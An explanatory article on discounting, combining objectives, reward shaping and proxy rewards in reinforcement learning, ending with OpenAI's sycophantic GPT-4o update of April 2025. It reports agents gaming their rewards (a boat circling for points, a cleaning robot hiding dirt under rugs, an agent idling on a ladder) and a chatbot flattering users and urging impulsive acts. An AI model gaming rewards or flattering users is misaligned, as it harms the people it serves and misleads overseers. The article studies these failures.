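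A fixed-horizon total also satisfies the condition, because its end date is fixed. A moving window doesn't, so it can lead to endless postponement. Even the hyperbolic curve is consistent if the designer ties its weights to calendar dates. At the gym door, the person would then keep the original weights of 1/2 and 1/3, value exercising at −8 + 10 = 2, and exercise. However, two otherwise identical planners can then disagree because one started earlier, since a planner that starts at the gym door goes home.

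Slight inconsistency does little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, judged from the first step, by the accumulated differences between the discount weights used at different steps. Therefore, neither rounding errors in γ nor ignoring rewards beyond a sufficiently distant cut-off can cause serious trouble. They also note that game-playing programs commonly search to a fixed depth, yet inconsistency rarely seems to cause them serious problems, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

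### A planner that expects to change its mind

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that a planner that knows its weights will shift can treat the decision at each step as a move by a separate player in a game. Each player has its own discount weights and controls one action. The planner looks for a sub-game perfect equilibrium, a policy that no player would gain by abandoning at its own turn if all the others follow it.

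In a short game, the planner can find one by working backwards. In one of their examples, the first player can take 4 points and end the game, or take 1 point and let the second player decide. The second player can then take 3 points immediately, or 1 point followed by 3. The first player weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2, so it prefers the sequence 1, 1, 3, which is worth 9 to it. But the second player weights the last two steps 3 and 1, so it would take the immediate 3 points. Passing would therefore be worth 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 to the first player, so it takes the 4 points at the start, which are worth 8.

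Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists under mild conditions, but it need not be unique. Suppose a planner faces the stopping problem again, with rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and cares only about the current step and the next. A player waits for the larger reward if it expects the next player to stop, and otherwise stops, because waiting would bring no reward within its window. Stopping at every odd step and stopping at every even step are therefore both equilibria, but the first earns 1/2 and the second earns 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter regard the choice between equilibria as another reason to avoid inconsistent discounting. The planner also has to know exactly how its weights will change.

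Mathematicians are still working out how to compute these equilibria. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) develops a method for problems that never end, which gives the planner a small incentive to randomise its choices. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) studies planners that must learn the equilibrium by trial and error in continuous time, and describes progress on that problem as very limited.

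### Two consistent objectives with an inconsistent sum

A designer doesn't need an unusual discount curve to run into this problem. Suppose a planner gives equal weight to a short-term objective with γ = 0.5 and a long-term objective with γ = 0.99, and both count the same points. A point t steps away then has weight

w(t) = 0.5 × 0.5^t + 0.5 × 0.99^t

The planner can have 1 point now or 1.2 points one step later. The immediate point is worth 1 and the later reward is worth 0.745 × 1.2 = 0.894, so it takes the 1 point. If the same choice is between steps 10 and 11, the earlier reward is worth 0.453 and the later one 0.537, so the planner intends to wait. But if it re-plans at step 10 and restarts the weights from there, the comparison is again 1 against 0.894, and it takes the 1 point.

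Each objective alone would have been consistent. The 1 point is always better under the short-term objective, because 0.5 × 1.2 is only 0.6, and waiting is always better under the long-term objective, because 0.99 × 1.2 is 1.188. When the two are added, the short-term objective contributes half the weight on an immediate reward but only about 0.1% of the weight on a reward ten steps away. The planner therefore plans to wait when the choice is far off, but takes the 1 point once the choice is immediate.

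The gym example has the same structure. Averaging γ^t evenly over every discount factor γ from 0 to 1 gives exactly 1/(1 + t), so hyperbolic discounting averages a continuous range of objectives, each of which is consistent on its own.

In a mixture of constant discount factors, the most patient one eventually dominates. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) proves that a mixture of hyperbolic discount functions, each of the form 1/(1 + ht), instead has a long-term rate equal to the weighted harmonic mean of the individual rates h. An equal mixture of the rates 1 and 0.1 therefore approaches a rate of about 0.18, which is close to the patient component's rate but above it.

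### What the planner has to remember

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how badly a simple sum can turn out. An agent chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 on an objective with γ = 0.5, and work earns 0.3 on an objective with γ = 0.9. Adding the two values gives:

| Plan | Value on the first day |
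|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day and then work. The next day the agent faces the same table, so it plays again and puts off work until the following day. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan of the four.

Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights can solve this in general. In the proof, a solution must meet several conditions together. The individual objectives and the combined preference must all obey the standard axioms of expected utility and be time-consistent. If two plans are equally good under every individual objective, they must be equally good under the combined preference. The method must work for any set of individual objectives, and each objective must be able to affect the result.

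An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that, with these properties, the combined value must be a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus a constant. If two plans differ only from tomorrow onward, the planner weights tomorrow's values by w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂ today, but will weight them by w₁ and w₂ tomorrow. Today's and tomorrow's rankings agree for every such pair of plans only if the two sets of weights are in the same proportion, which requires γ₁ = γ₂. If the discount factors differ, the properties cannot all hold.

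Pitis proposes letting the weights change over time. After each step, the planner multiplies each objective's weight by its own discount factor. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent now chooses to work.

The planner's reward now depends on history. A day of play counts for 0.5 at the start and 0.25 a day later, even though the situation and the action are the same. The reward is non-Markovian, meaning that the current state and action are not enough to determine it. Storing the complete history would be impractical, but Pitis shows that the planner needs only one extra number per objective, the running product of that objective's discount factors relative to the combined discount factor. If all the discount factors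 are constant, this product depends only on how many steps have passed, so the planner only needs to count steps from the start of the plan.

A simpler option is to use the same discount factor for every objective and express their importance only through the weights. A fixed weighted sum is then consistent, but this removes the difference in time scale that the designer wanted to represent.

### Serving people of unequal patience

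The same mathematics applies when the objectives belong to different people. Pitis mentions a household robot that serves Alice and Bob, who may well discount the future differently. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.99, Bob's is 0.5, and the robot starts by giving them equal weight. If it updates the weights to keep its plans consistent, Bob has about 0.1% of the total weight after ten steps. If it resets the weights to equal at every step, Bob still has half the weight, but the robot repeatedly departs from its earlier plans.

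Bob might reasonably object to the first arrangement. At the start, he cared very little about what would happen ten steps later, so the plan gave his preferences little weight at that step. When that step arrives, he cares as much about the present as he ever did, but the robot still gives his preferences little weight.

Economists call this a first-period dictatorship, since the preferences held at the first step determine everything afterwards. It follows from Koopmans's stationarity, a form of consistency, and some mild further assumptions. Pitis considers this a strong argument against basing long-term policy on consistency alone, because people's preferences change and a current generation shouldn't have to carry out its ancestors' wishes.

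Pitis offers two compromises. One is to commit for N steps and then reset the weights. Because of discounting, the first planner loses little value this way. In the work-and-play example, playing once and then working for 30 days is already worth more than 3.00 to the first-day agent, whatever happens next. The other compromise, called historical discounting, blends a little of the present preferences into the weights at each step, so the influence of old preferences fades gradually. A setting η controls how much of the old weights is kept, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

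Pitis tests this in a version of the example where the agent's preferences shift over the first ten days, until it values playing once every ten days. With η = 0, the agent plays for five days before settling into the new pattern, and the first-day agent values the result at 2.635. With η = 1, it plays once and then works forever, never adapting to its new preferences, and the first-day value is 3.200. With η = 0.95, it plays once, works for 23 days, and then plays every tenth day. This agent does respond to its new preferences, and its first-day value is 3.163, about 1% lower than with η = 1.

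That is only one small example. There is no neutral way to choose η, since it determines how much a past decision should bind people now. Pitis also leaves open how to set the combined discount factor and calls this a normative question. The theory assumes that everyone's values are on a common scale and that the planner applies one set of probabilities to all of them.

### Weighted sums, constraints and strict priority

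Designers don't have to add objectives together. They can pursue the long-term goal subject to a minimum on the short-term one, or rank the objectives so that the second matters only when the first is tied. The differences show up even in a single decision with no discounting. Suppose a warehouse manager has these plans to choose from:

| Plan | Parcels delivered today | Fleet condition in a year (0–100) | Equal-weight average |
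|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 100 | 5 | 52.5 |
| Light service | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Steady | 58 | 45 | 51.5 |
| Overhaul | 10 | 100 | 55 |

The manager, looking at the table, would choose Steady, which delivers a fair number of parcels and keeps the fleet in usable condition.

With equal weights, the planner chooses Overhaul, which leaves nearly all of today's customers without their parcels. It still chooses Overhaul with 51% of the weight on parcels, and switches to Rush at 52%. Steady beats Rush only if parcels get less than 48.8% of the weight, and beats Overhaul only if they get more than 53.4%, so no weighting selects it. A weighted sum allows any loss on one objective if the gain on the other is large enough, so the planner can reject every balanced plan.

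With a constraint, the manager might ask for the best fleet condition that still allows at least 60 deliveries today. The planner then chooses Light service. It rejects Steady for missing the minimum by two parcels, even though Steady would add 35 points of fleet condition. Light service also delivers 40 fewer parcels than Rush in exchange for 5 more points. A minimum of 55 would have produced Steady, but the manager would need to know roughly what was achievable before choosing that number. Replacing the hard limit with a penalty for each missing parcel would let the planner accept a small shortfall, but the penalty is another weight to choose.

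Strict priority avoids choosing any number, but it ignores the second objective almost completely. That objective matters only in an exact tie, and ties are rare when a planner is comparing estimates. The planner chooses Rush and wrecks the fleet if deliveries come first, and chooses Overhaul if fleet condition comes first. Strict priority makes most sense when the designer would accept no amount of one thing in exchange for another, as with a rule against running people over.

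A constraint that covers more than one step needs memory, much as Pitis's weights do. A robot that may miss ten parcels a month, for example, has to keep track of how many it has already missed. If it re-planned each morning with a fresh allowance of ten, it could miss ten every day.

Strict priority is time-consistent even when the objectives have different constant discount factors. Moving a comparison one step into the future multiplies the difference on each objective by a positive number, which cannot change which plan is better on the first objective, or on the second if the plans tie on the first. Strict priority violates continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility, because no improvement in the lower objective can make up for even a tiny risk to the higher one. Pitis's theorem therefore does not apply to it. But in the work-and-play example, an agent following strict priority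 would either work forever or play forever.

### Testing consistent against inconsistent agents

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) built an agent that approximates hyperbolic discounting by learning values at several constant discount factors and adding those values with fixed weights. They found that learning values at several horizons often improved a strong game-playing agent, even without hyperbolic discounting.

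Moghimi and colleagues point out that such an agent restarts its discount curve at every step, so it is naive in Skalse and Abate's sense. Their version multiplies each weight by its discount factor as time passes, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. This is Pitis's update for constant discount factors, and it makes the agent resolute, so it follows the preferences it had at the start of the game.

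They compared the two agents on 50 Atari games, using ten discount factors for each. The consistent agent scored higher in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18.14%. However, it could also observe how much time had passed, which is useful in many games. When they gave the inconsistent agent the same information, the consistent agent still scored higher in 33 games, but the median improvement fell to 8.02%. This comparison is fairer, and it suggests that a good part of the original advantage came from observing the elapsed time.

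The consistent agent also becomes more patient as a game goes on, because the weights shift toward the highest discount factor, so some of its advantage might come from looking further ahead. It did better in 36 games than an agent that learned the same ten sets of values but always acted on the most patient one, with a median improvement of 17.0%. Patience alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, though that agent also had no clock. The evidence favours consistency, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, because each game had only three training runs, each a fifth of the usual length, and the experimenters left out several especially hard games.

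Moghimi and colleagues also separate impatience from aversion to risk. Their method tracks the full range of possible returns, along with the rewards collected so far, so a designer can choose a discount curve and an attitude to risk independently. When they replaced a constant discount factor of 0.8 with hyperbolic discounting in a small grid with six possible destinations, a risk-neutral agent chose a nearer destination, but two risk-averse agents chose more distant ones. The hyperbolic curve is steeper at first and flatter later, so it favoured both a nearby gamble and a distant safe reward.

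They also simulated an investor who could pay for one goal halfway through 30 periods and for another, twice as valuable, at the end. A risk-neutral investor bought the early goal in about 23% of runs without discounting and 44% with hyperbolic discounting. An investor who cared only about the average of the worst tenth of outcomes bought it in 84% to 89% of runs, with or without discounting, so an observer could easily mistake risk aversion for a preference for earlier rewards.

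The investment experiment is weaker evidence about the shape of the discount curve. The hyperbolic investor gave the final goal 70% of the weight of the early one, while the comparison investor with γ = 0.99 gave it 86%. A constant γ of about 0.976 would also have given 70%, so the investors could have behaved differently because of how strongly each discounted over those 15 periods.

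## Short-term rewards as stand-ins for long-term goals

A planner can have a single, consistent long-term objective and still be unable to learn from it. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for reaching a loading dock, and getting there takes 20 correct left-or-right turns in a row. A robot that turns at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Every other attempt scores 0, so one with 19 correct turns scores the same as one with none. Engineers call a reward like this sparse.

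If the designer also gives a small reward for each correct turn, the robot can learn the turns one at a time, with about two tries for each. Engineers call this reward shaping, and it can make a hopeless training problem easy. But the robot now maximises the small rewards as well as the large one, and the best way to collect them may not lead to the dock.

Training on a sparse reward sometimes works. Randløv's (1998) *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") described an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle when its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. It fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. Learning was slow partly because a fall could result from any of several earlier handlebar movements, and the penalty didn't indicate which.

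A sparse reward also has an advantage, because the trainer only has to know which outcomes are good or bad, not how to bring them about. Randløv's example is Gerald Tesauro's backgammon agent, which played more than a million games against itself, came close to expert strength by 1995, and found a better way to play one opening than the experts had. Backgammon suits this kind of training because even a badly played game ends with a winner, whereas a robot that wanders at random may never reach the dock.

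### A bicycle and a boat that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) moved on to a harder task: balancing the bicycle while riding it to a particular place. They rewarded the agent for moving closer to the goal. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the agent could then earn unlimited reward by riding in small circles without ever arriving.

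In a simplified version, a bicycle starts 100 metres from the goal, covers 10 metres per step and earns 100 points on arrival. With γ = 0.99, riding straight there is worth about 91 points. Suppose the designer adds 1 point for every metre the bicycle moves closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight there is then worth about 187 points. But riding 10 metres away and 10 metres back, over and over, earns 10 points on every second step forever, which is worth about 497.

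OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle, repeatedly hitting three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

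DeepMind (2020) classes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. This reward was already part of the game, not added by OpenAI. Human players presumably want to finish the race anyway and hit the targets on their way round, so the score can be a fair measure of how well people race but a bad objective for an agent with no other reason to finish.

### A bonus that cancels out

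Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without changing the best policy. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential, which indicates roughly how promising that state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to a next state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back usually incurs a penalty. To see the effect on the return, call the states the agent passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. After discounting, the first three bonuses are

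γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)

γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁)

γ³φ(s₃) − γ²φ(s₂)

The term γφ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and so does γ²φ(s₂). Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After T steps, only the two ends are left:

γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

If the task ends in a state with potential 0, the first of these terms is 0. If the task never ends, that term shrinks toward 0, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases the bonuses add up to −φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

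For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Riding from 100 metres away to 110 metres away then loses 8.9 points, and riding back gains 11. Each round trip still yields a small net gain, but the discounted gains from endless round trips add up to exactly 100 points, the same total in bonuses that the bicycle gets by riding straight to the goal.

| Training reward | Ride straight to the goal | Ride back and forth forever |
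|---|---|---|
| Arrival only | 91 | 0 |
| Arrival, plus 1 point per metre closer | 187 | 497 |
| Arrival, plus potential-based bonus | 191 | 100 |

With the potential-based bonus, the gap between the two policies is 91 points, the same as with the arrival reward alone. Without an arrival reward, the bonus would not help, because every policy would earn the same. If the boat had a potential that rose with the distance covered around the course, it would gain nothing by staying in the lagoon, but only if the designer also replaced the points for targets with points for finishing.

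The same method would stop the warehouse robot from staying in its charger to earn 3 points per step. If a full battery instead has a potential of 3 and there is no discounting, the robot gains 3 points when it charges, gets nothing for staying charged, and loses the 3 points when the shift ends. Charging for the whole shift then earns 0, while charging once and then delivering earns 3, the number of parcels delivered.

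Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. One reason is that if an agent can gain a net bonus by going round a loop, looping may bring more reward than reaching the goal in some environments. A designer who knows the environment has more freedom in choosing bonuses, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

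Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of the value of each action and correct it with experience. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives the potential-based bonus makes the same corrections as an agent without the bonus whose initial estimates come from the potential. The potential therefore works as a first guess about value, which experience can correct. A plain bonus changes what the agent is maximising, so more experience only makes the agent better at collecting the bonus.

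### What shaping leaves unsolved

The proof is only about which policy is best, so an agent may still fail to find that policy. The ideal potential is the true long-term value of each state, but designers rarely know those values in advance, so they use rough substitutes such as the distance to the goal.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested several substitutes on agents that could see only a small area around themselves. In one task, the agent had to cross a line of lava through a single gap to reach a goal on the other side. Each version had ten training runs:

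| Training reward | Success after training | Deaths in lava early in training |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 76% | 22.5% |
| Goal, plus potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 53.3% |
| Goal, plus potential from shortest safe path | 93% | 28.9% |
| Goal, plus a plain bonus for getting closer | 0% | 7.7% |

The plain bonus used the same straight-line distances as the first potential but did not penalize moving away from the goal. In 20 runs with this bonus, ten on this task and ten on an easier one, no agent learned to reach the goal, and the agents went in loops in nearly every episode. This is good evidence that the problem seen in the bicycle task also occurs with a modern training algorithm.

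The straight-line potential avoided that failure but did not clearly improve on the sparse reward, since the difference between 61% and 76% could easily be due to chance. A straight line to the goal often runs through the lava. The shortest-path potential did help, because it led agents to the gap, but calculating it required someone to supply a map.

Both potentials also caused more deaths early in training. They were negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where the potential has to be 0 for the cancellation to work. An agent halfway to the goal therefore received a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava, but at most about 0.12 for a step toward the goal under the straight-line version. Over a whole episode, dying and succeeding bring the same total bonus, so lava is never the best choice. But an untrained agent responds to individual rewards before it has learned what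 follows them. In a simulation the extra deaths only waste time, whereas a real robot could be wrecked before training finished.

Some runs failed for unexplained reasons. On the easier task, which had a wall in place of the lava, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential and a narrower view never learned, although all ten runs with the sparse reward did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small bonus an agent receives for standing still when γ is below 1 and the potential is negative. They shifted the potential to turn this bonus into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed.

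Shaping also cannot correct the reward it is added to. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot on the number of floor cells that a sensor registered as clean, with a potential-based bonus for approaching dirt or the bin. The robot covered dirt with rugs and took none of it to the bin, reaching a proxy score of 23 out of 24 and a true score of 0. This was one agent in one small layout, but the result is what we would expect from the proof, because covering dirt was already among the best policies under the sensor's score and the bonus did not change that.

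### Treating means as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small reward for an intermediate step can do as much harm as the environment allows. They study proxy rewards that mix the true reward with the value of each state, so the agent earns points both for what people want and for whatever usually leads to it.

They consider jobs that never end, and rank policies by their long-run average reward. In this setting, the value V* of a state is the extra total reward that the best policy collects by starting there, compared with earning its long-run average from the first step. A proxy r̂ conflates the true reward r with V* if

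c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V*

for some positive number c, some constant k, and some β above 0 and up to 1. The numbers c and k are there because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best. The important quantity is β, the degree of conflation. At β = 0 the proxy would be the true reward, and at β = 1 it is pure value.

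Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". Here the chance of leaving the common state is 0.01 per step, and the goal is worth M = 20 points:

| State | True reward | Result of "move" | Value, relative to the common state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 1% chance of reaching the middle state | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | Goes to the goal | 18.6 |
| Goal | 20 | Returns to the common state | 19.8 |

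The agent can also stay in the common state or the middle state indefinitely, but it always leaves the goal after one step. The best policy is always to move. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the common state, one in the middle and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. The worst policy moves to the middle state and stays there, earning −1 per step.

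Suppose the designer gives the middle state a reward of 1 instead of −1, to encourage the agent on its way. Under this proxy, the full cycle earns 21 points in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the middle earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore stay in the middle, which is the worst policy by the true reward. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 for the middle state has the same effect, even though the reward for reaching the goal is still 20.

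A small error has such a large effect because the agent can spend nearly all its time in the middle state, while no policy can spend more than about 1% of its time at the goal. In this example, a β of only about 0.06 is enough to make staying in the middle the best policy under the proxy. The middle state's value is nearly as high as the goal's, so even 6% of it outweighs the true penalty for being there.

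Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the three-state environment. For any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1 if the goal's reward M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. Their proof covers all cases where that chance is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For β = 0.1, that means a chance below about 3% and M above 900. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the proxy also fails in the example with M = 20, which is well outside them.

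The theorem shows that for any given degree of conflation, there is an environment in which it is disastrous, but a small conflation can still be harmless in other environments. With M = 20 and a 1% chance of leaving, a β of 0.05 would leave the best policy unchanged. Conflation would also be harmless in this example if the agent couldn't stay in the middle, since it could then collect the extra reward only by going on to the goal.

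Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in environments where the agent can't often visit the highly rewarded states and can often visit other states that have high value but low reward. The bicycle's task seems to meet both conditions, because the bicycle can arrive only once but can approach the goal any number of times. They leave a general theorem to future work and concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real systems.

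They also give a hypothetical example of an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then builds up to longer periods. If the proxy rewards each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist gets the most reward by repeating the first exercise forever. The provider would surely notice and correct this fault, but the corrected therapist might end up repeating some other intermediate step.

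### Rewards learned from people's choices

OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from circling. But learning the reward from people's choices can introduce the same confusion of means and ends. The usual training formula assumes that people comparing two short fragments of behaviour consider only the rewards within each fragment, when they also consider what each fragment is likely to lead to.

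Van Roy uses a grid to illustrate the problem. A robot earns 1 point for reaching a treasure in the corner and 0 everywhere else. Two fragments that don't reach the treasure both earn 0, so the formula predicts that people will choose between them at random, but people would tend to prefer a fragment that moves toward the treasure. The reward model can fit those choices only by assigning higher rewards to squares near the treasure, and a robot trained on that model may then earn points for standing near the treasure.

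Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a fragment by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. They prove that if every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, the agent would learn rewards of about 0, 18.6 and 19.8. Staying in the middle would then appear to earn 18.6 per step, compared with about 0.4 for the full cycle. With longer fragments, the learned reward mixes reward and value.

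Something close to this happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents on reward functions learned from people. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high at the top because reaching it is a sensible step toward the key, and the agent could keep collecting that reward by staying. In this setting, getting the key would have ended the game, so the agent would have received no further reward.

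Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose changing the formula to match how people choose. They score a fragment by its rewards plus the value of its end state:

score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_(T−1)) + V(s_T)

The reward model then learns both r and V from people's choices. In the treasure grid, it can fit a preference for approaching the treasure by giving the nearer squares a higher V and leaving their reward at 0. Comparisons between fragments that end in the same state are especially useful for separating r from V, because V cancels and only the rewards differ. For example, if people don't care whether a climber spent the five steps before that state on the ladder or on the floor, they don't value being on the ladder for its own sake.

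Marklund and Van Roy show that an agent can infer people's goals in this way even when people have mistaken beliefs about what will happen next, because V absorbs the mistakes. This is better than patching each fault as it appears. But it depends on people choosing roughly as the new formula assumes, and it may have to separate reward from value very accurately. In the three-state example, leaving 6% of the value in the reward would be enough to bring back the worst policy.

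### Goals that no reward expresses

All these repairs assume that some reward function expresses the true objective, even if the designer has not found it. The reward hypothesis is the claim that reward can express any goal. Whether it is true depends on what the reward can take into account and on what counts as expressing a goal.

Suppose a robot alternates between two junctions, A and B, and turns left or right at each. Its owner will accept a robot that always turns left or one that always turns right, but not a mixture, because people nearby need to be able to predict it. No reward based only on the current junction and turn can make both acceptable policies optimal without making the mixed ones optimal too. Say "always left" and "always right" both earn the highest possible return. Together they use each turn at each junction once, and so do the two mixed policies, "left at A, right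 at B" and "right at A, left at B". The two pairs therefore have the same total return. Neither mixed policy can earn more than the maximum, so both must earn exactly that.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) proves that limits like this exist whether people state a goal as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of possible histories. It also gives efficient methods for finding a suitable reward function when one exists. For the two junctions, the simplest solution is to reward only left turns, which selects one acceptable policy and rules out the other. If the owner wants to allow both, the robot can remember its last turn and earn a point for repeating it. As when combining objectives with different discount factors, adding memory may make possible a reward that seemed impossible.

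Memory cannot help with every goal, however. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2023) shows that a reward can express a person's preferences only if they satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility and a further axiom about how delay affects the weight of what follows. Strict priority between objectives violates continuity, one of the usual axioms, so a reward cannot express it.

Rewards can also fail to capture a preference for fairness. If two customers have an equal claim to the last parcel, the owner may prefer a random choice to giving it to either one for certain. But the expected reward of a random choice is an average of the rewards for the two outcomes, so it can never be higher than both. The owner could give the robot points for tossing a visible coin, but if every toss earns points, the robot has a reason to keep tossing and never deliver the parcel.

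## Judging long-term results by immediate feedback

Even when a reward could express a long-term goal, someone has to score the results, and the outcome that matters may come long after training ends. Trainers therefore tend to ask people for immediate ratings. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a conversation doesn't yet know whether the purchase was a good one. The rating is partly a forecast, so the assistant can get a higher rating by making the customer more optimistic about the purchase instead of helping them choose a better one.

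Suppose a customer asks about a television that has a 30% chance of suiting her. A good purchase is worth 1 point, a bad one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The television's expected value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so if the assistant describes it accurately, she buys nothing. If the assistant exaggerates until she believes the chance is 90%, she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, buys the television and gives a high rating. Training on such ratings makes exaggeration more likely, even though exaggeration leaves customers 0.4 points worse off on average.

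Marklund and colleagues' agents confused means with ends because people based their choices on what they expected to happen next. The shopping assistant adds another problem because it can change what the customer expects.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

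OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes in the update, taken together, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

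OpenAI did not give the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a balanced answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal, the balanced answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering answer wins whenever the primary signal's weight is below about 57%, even though each answer's scores on the two signals stay the same.

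OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update.

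The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI says it judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to win immediate approval will tend to do well on a test of immediate approval, so the good result partly repeated the training score.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the subject, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

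That diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI has not shown how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its account an early assessment. The case is better evidence that immediate approval can hide a serious fault than that the thumbs-up data caused the fault.

### Return visits as a longer-term measure

In its first post, OpenAI promised to revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no results. It also said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to.

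Return visits measure something later than a thumbs-up, but OpenAI was already using them when it prepared the update. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure by April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* adds that an internal team warned about the planned update's sycophancy, and that managers overrode the warning because engagement took priority.

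People may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes a man who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide, and lawsuits in which families and users allege that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and mental breakdowns. A tally of daily users would count them all the same way until the harm occurred. People inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users. The model remained sycophantic after the April rollback, and OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026, partly because the company found its potential for harm hard to contain.

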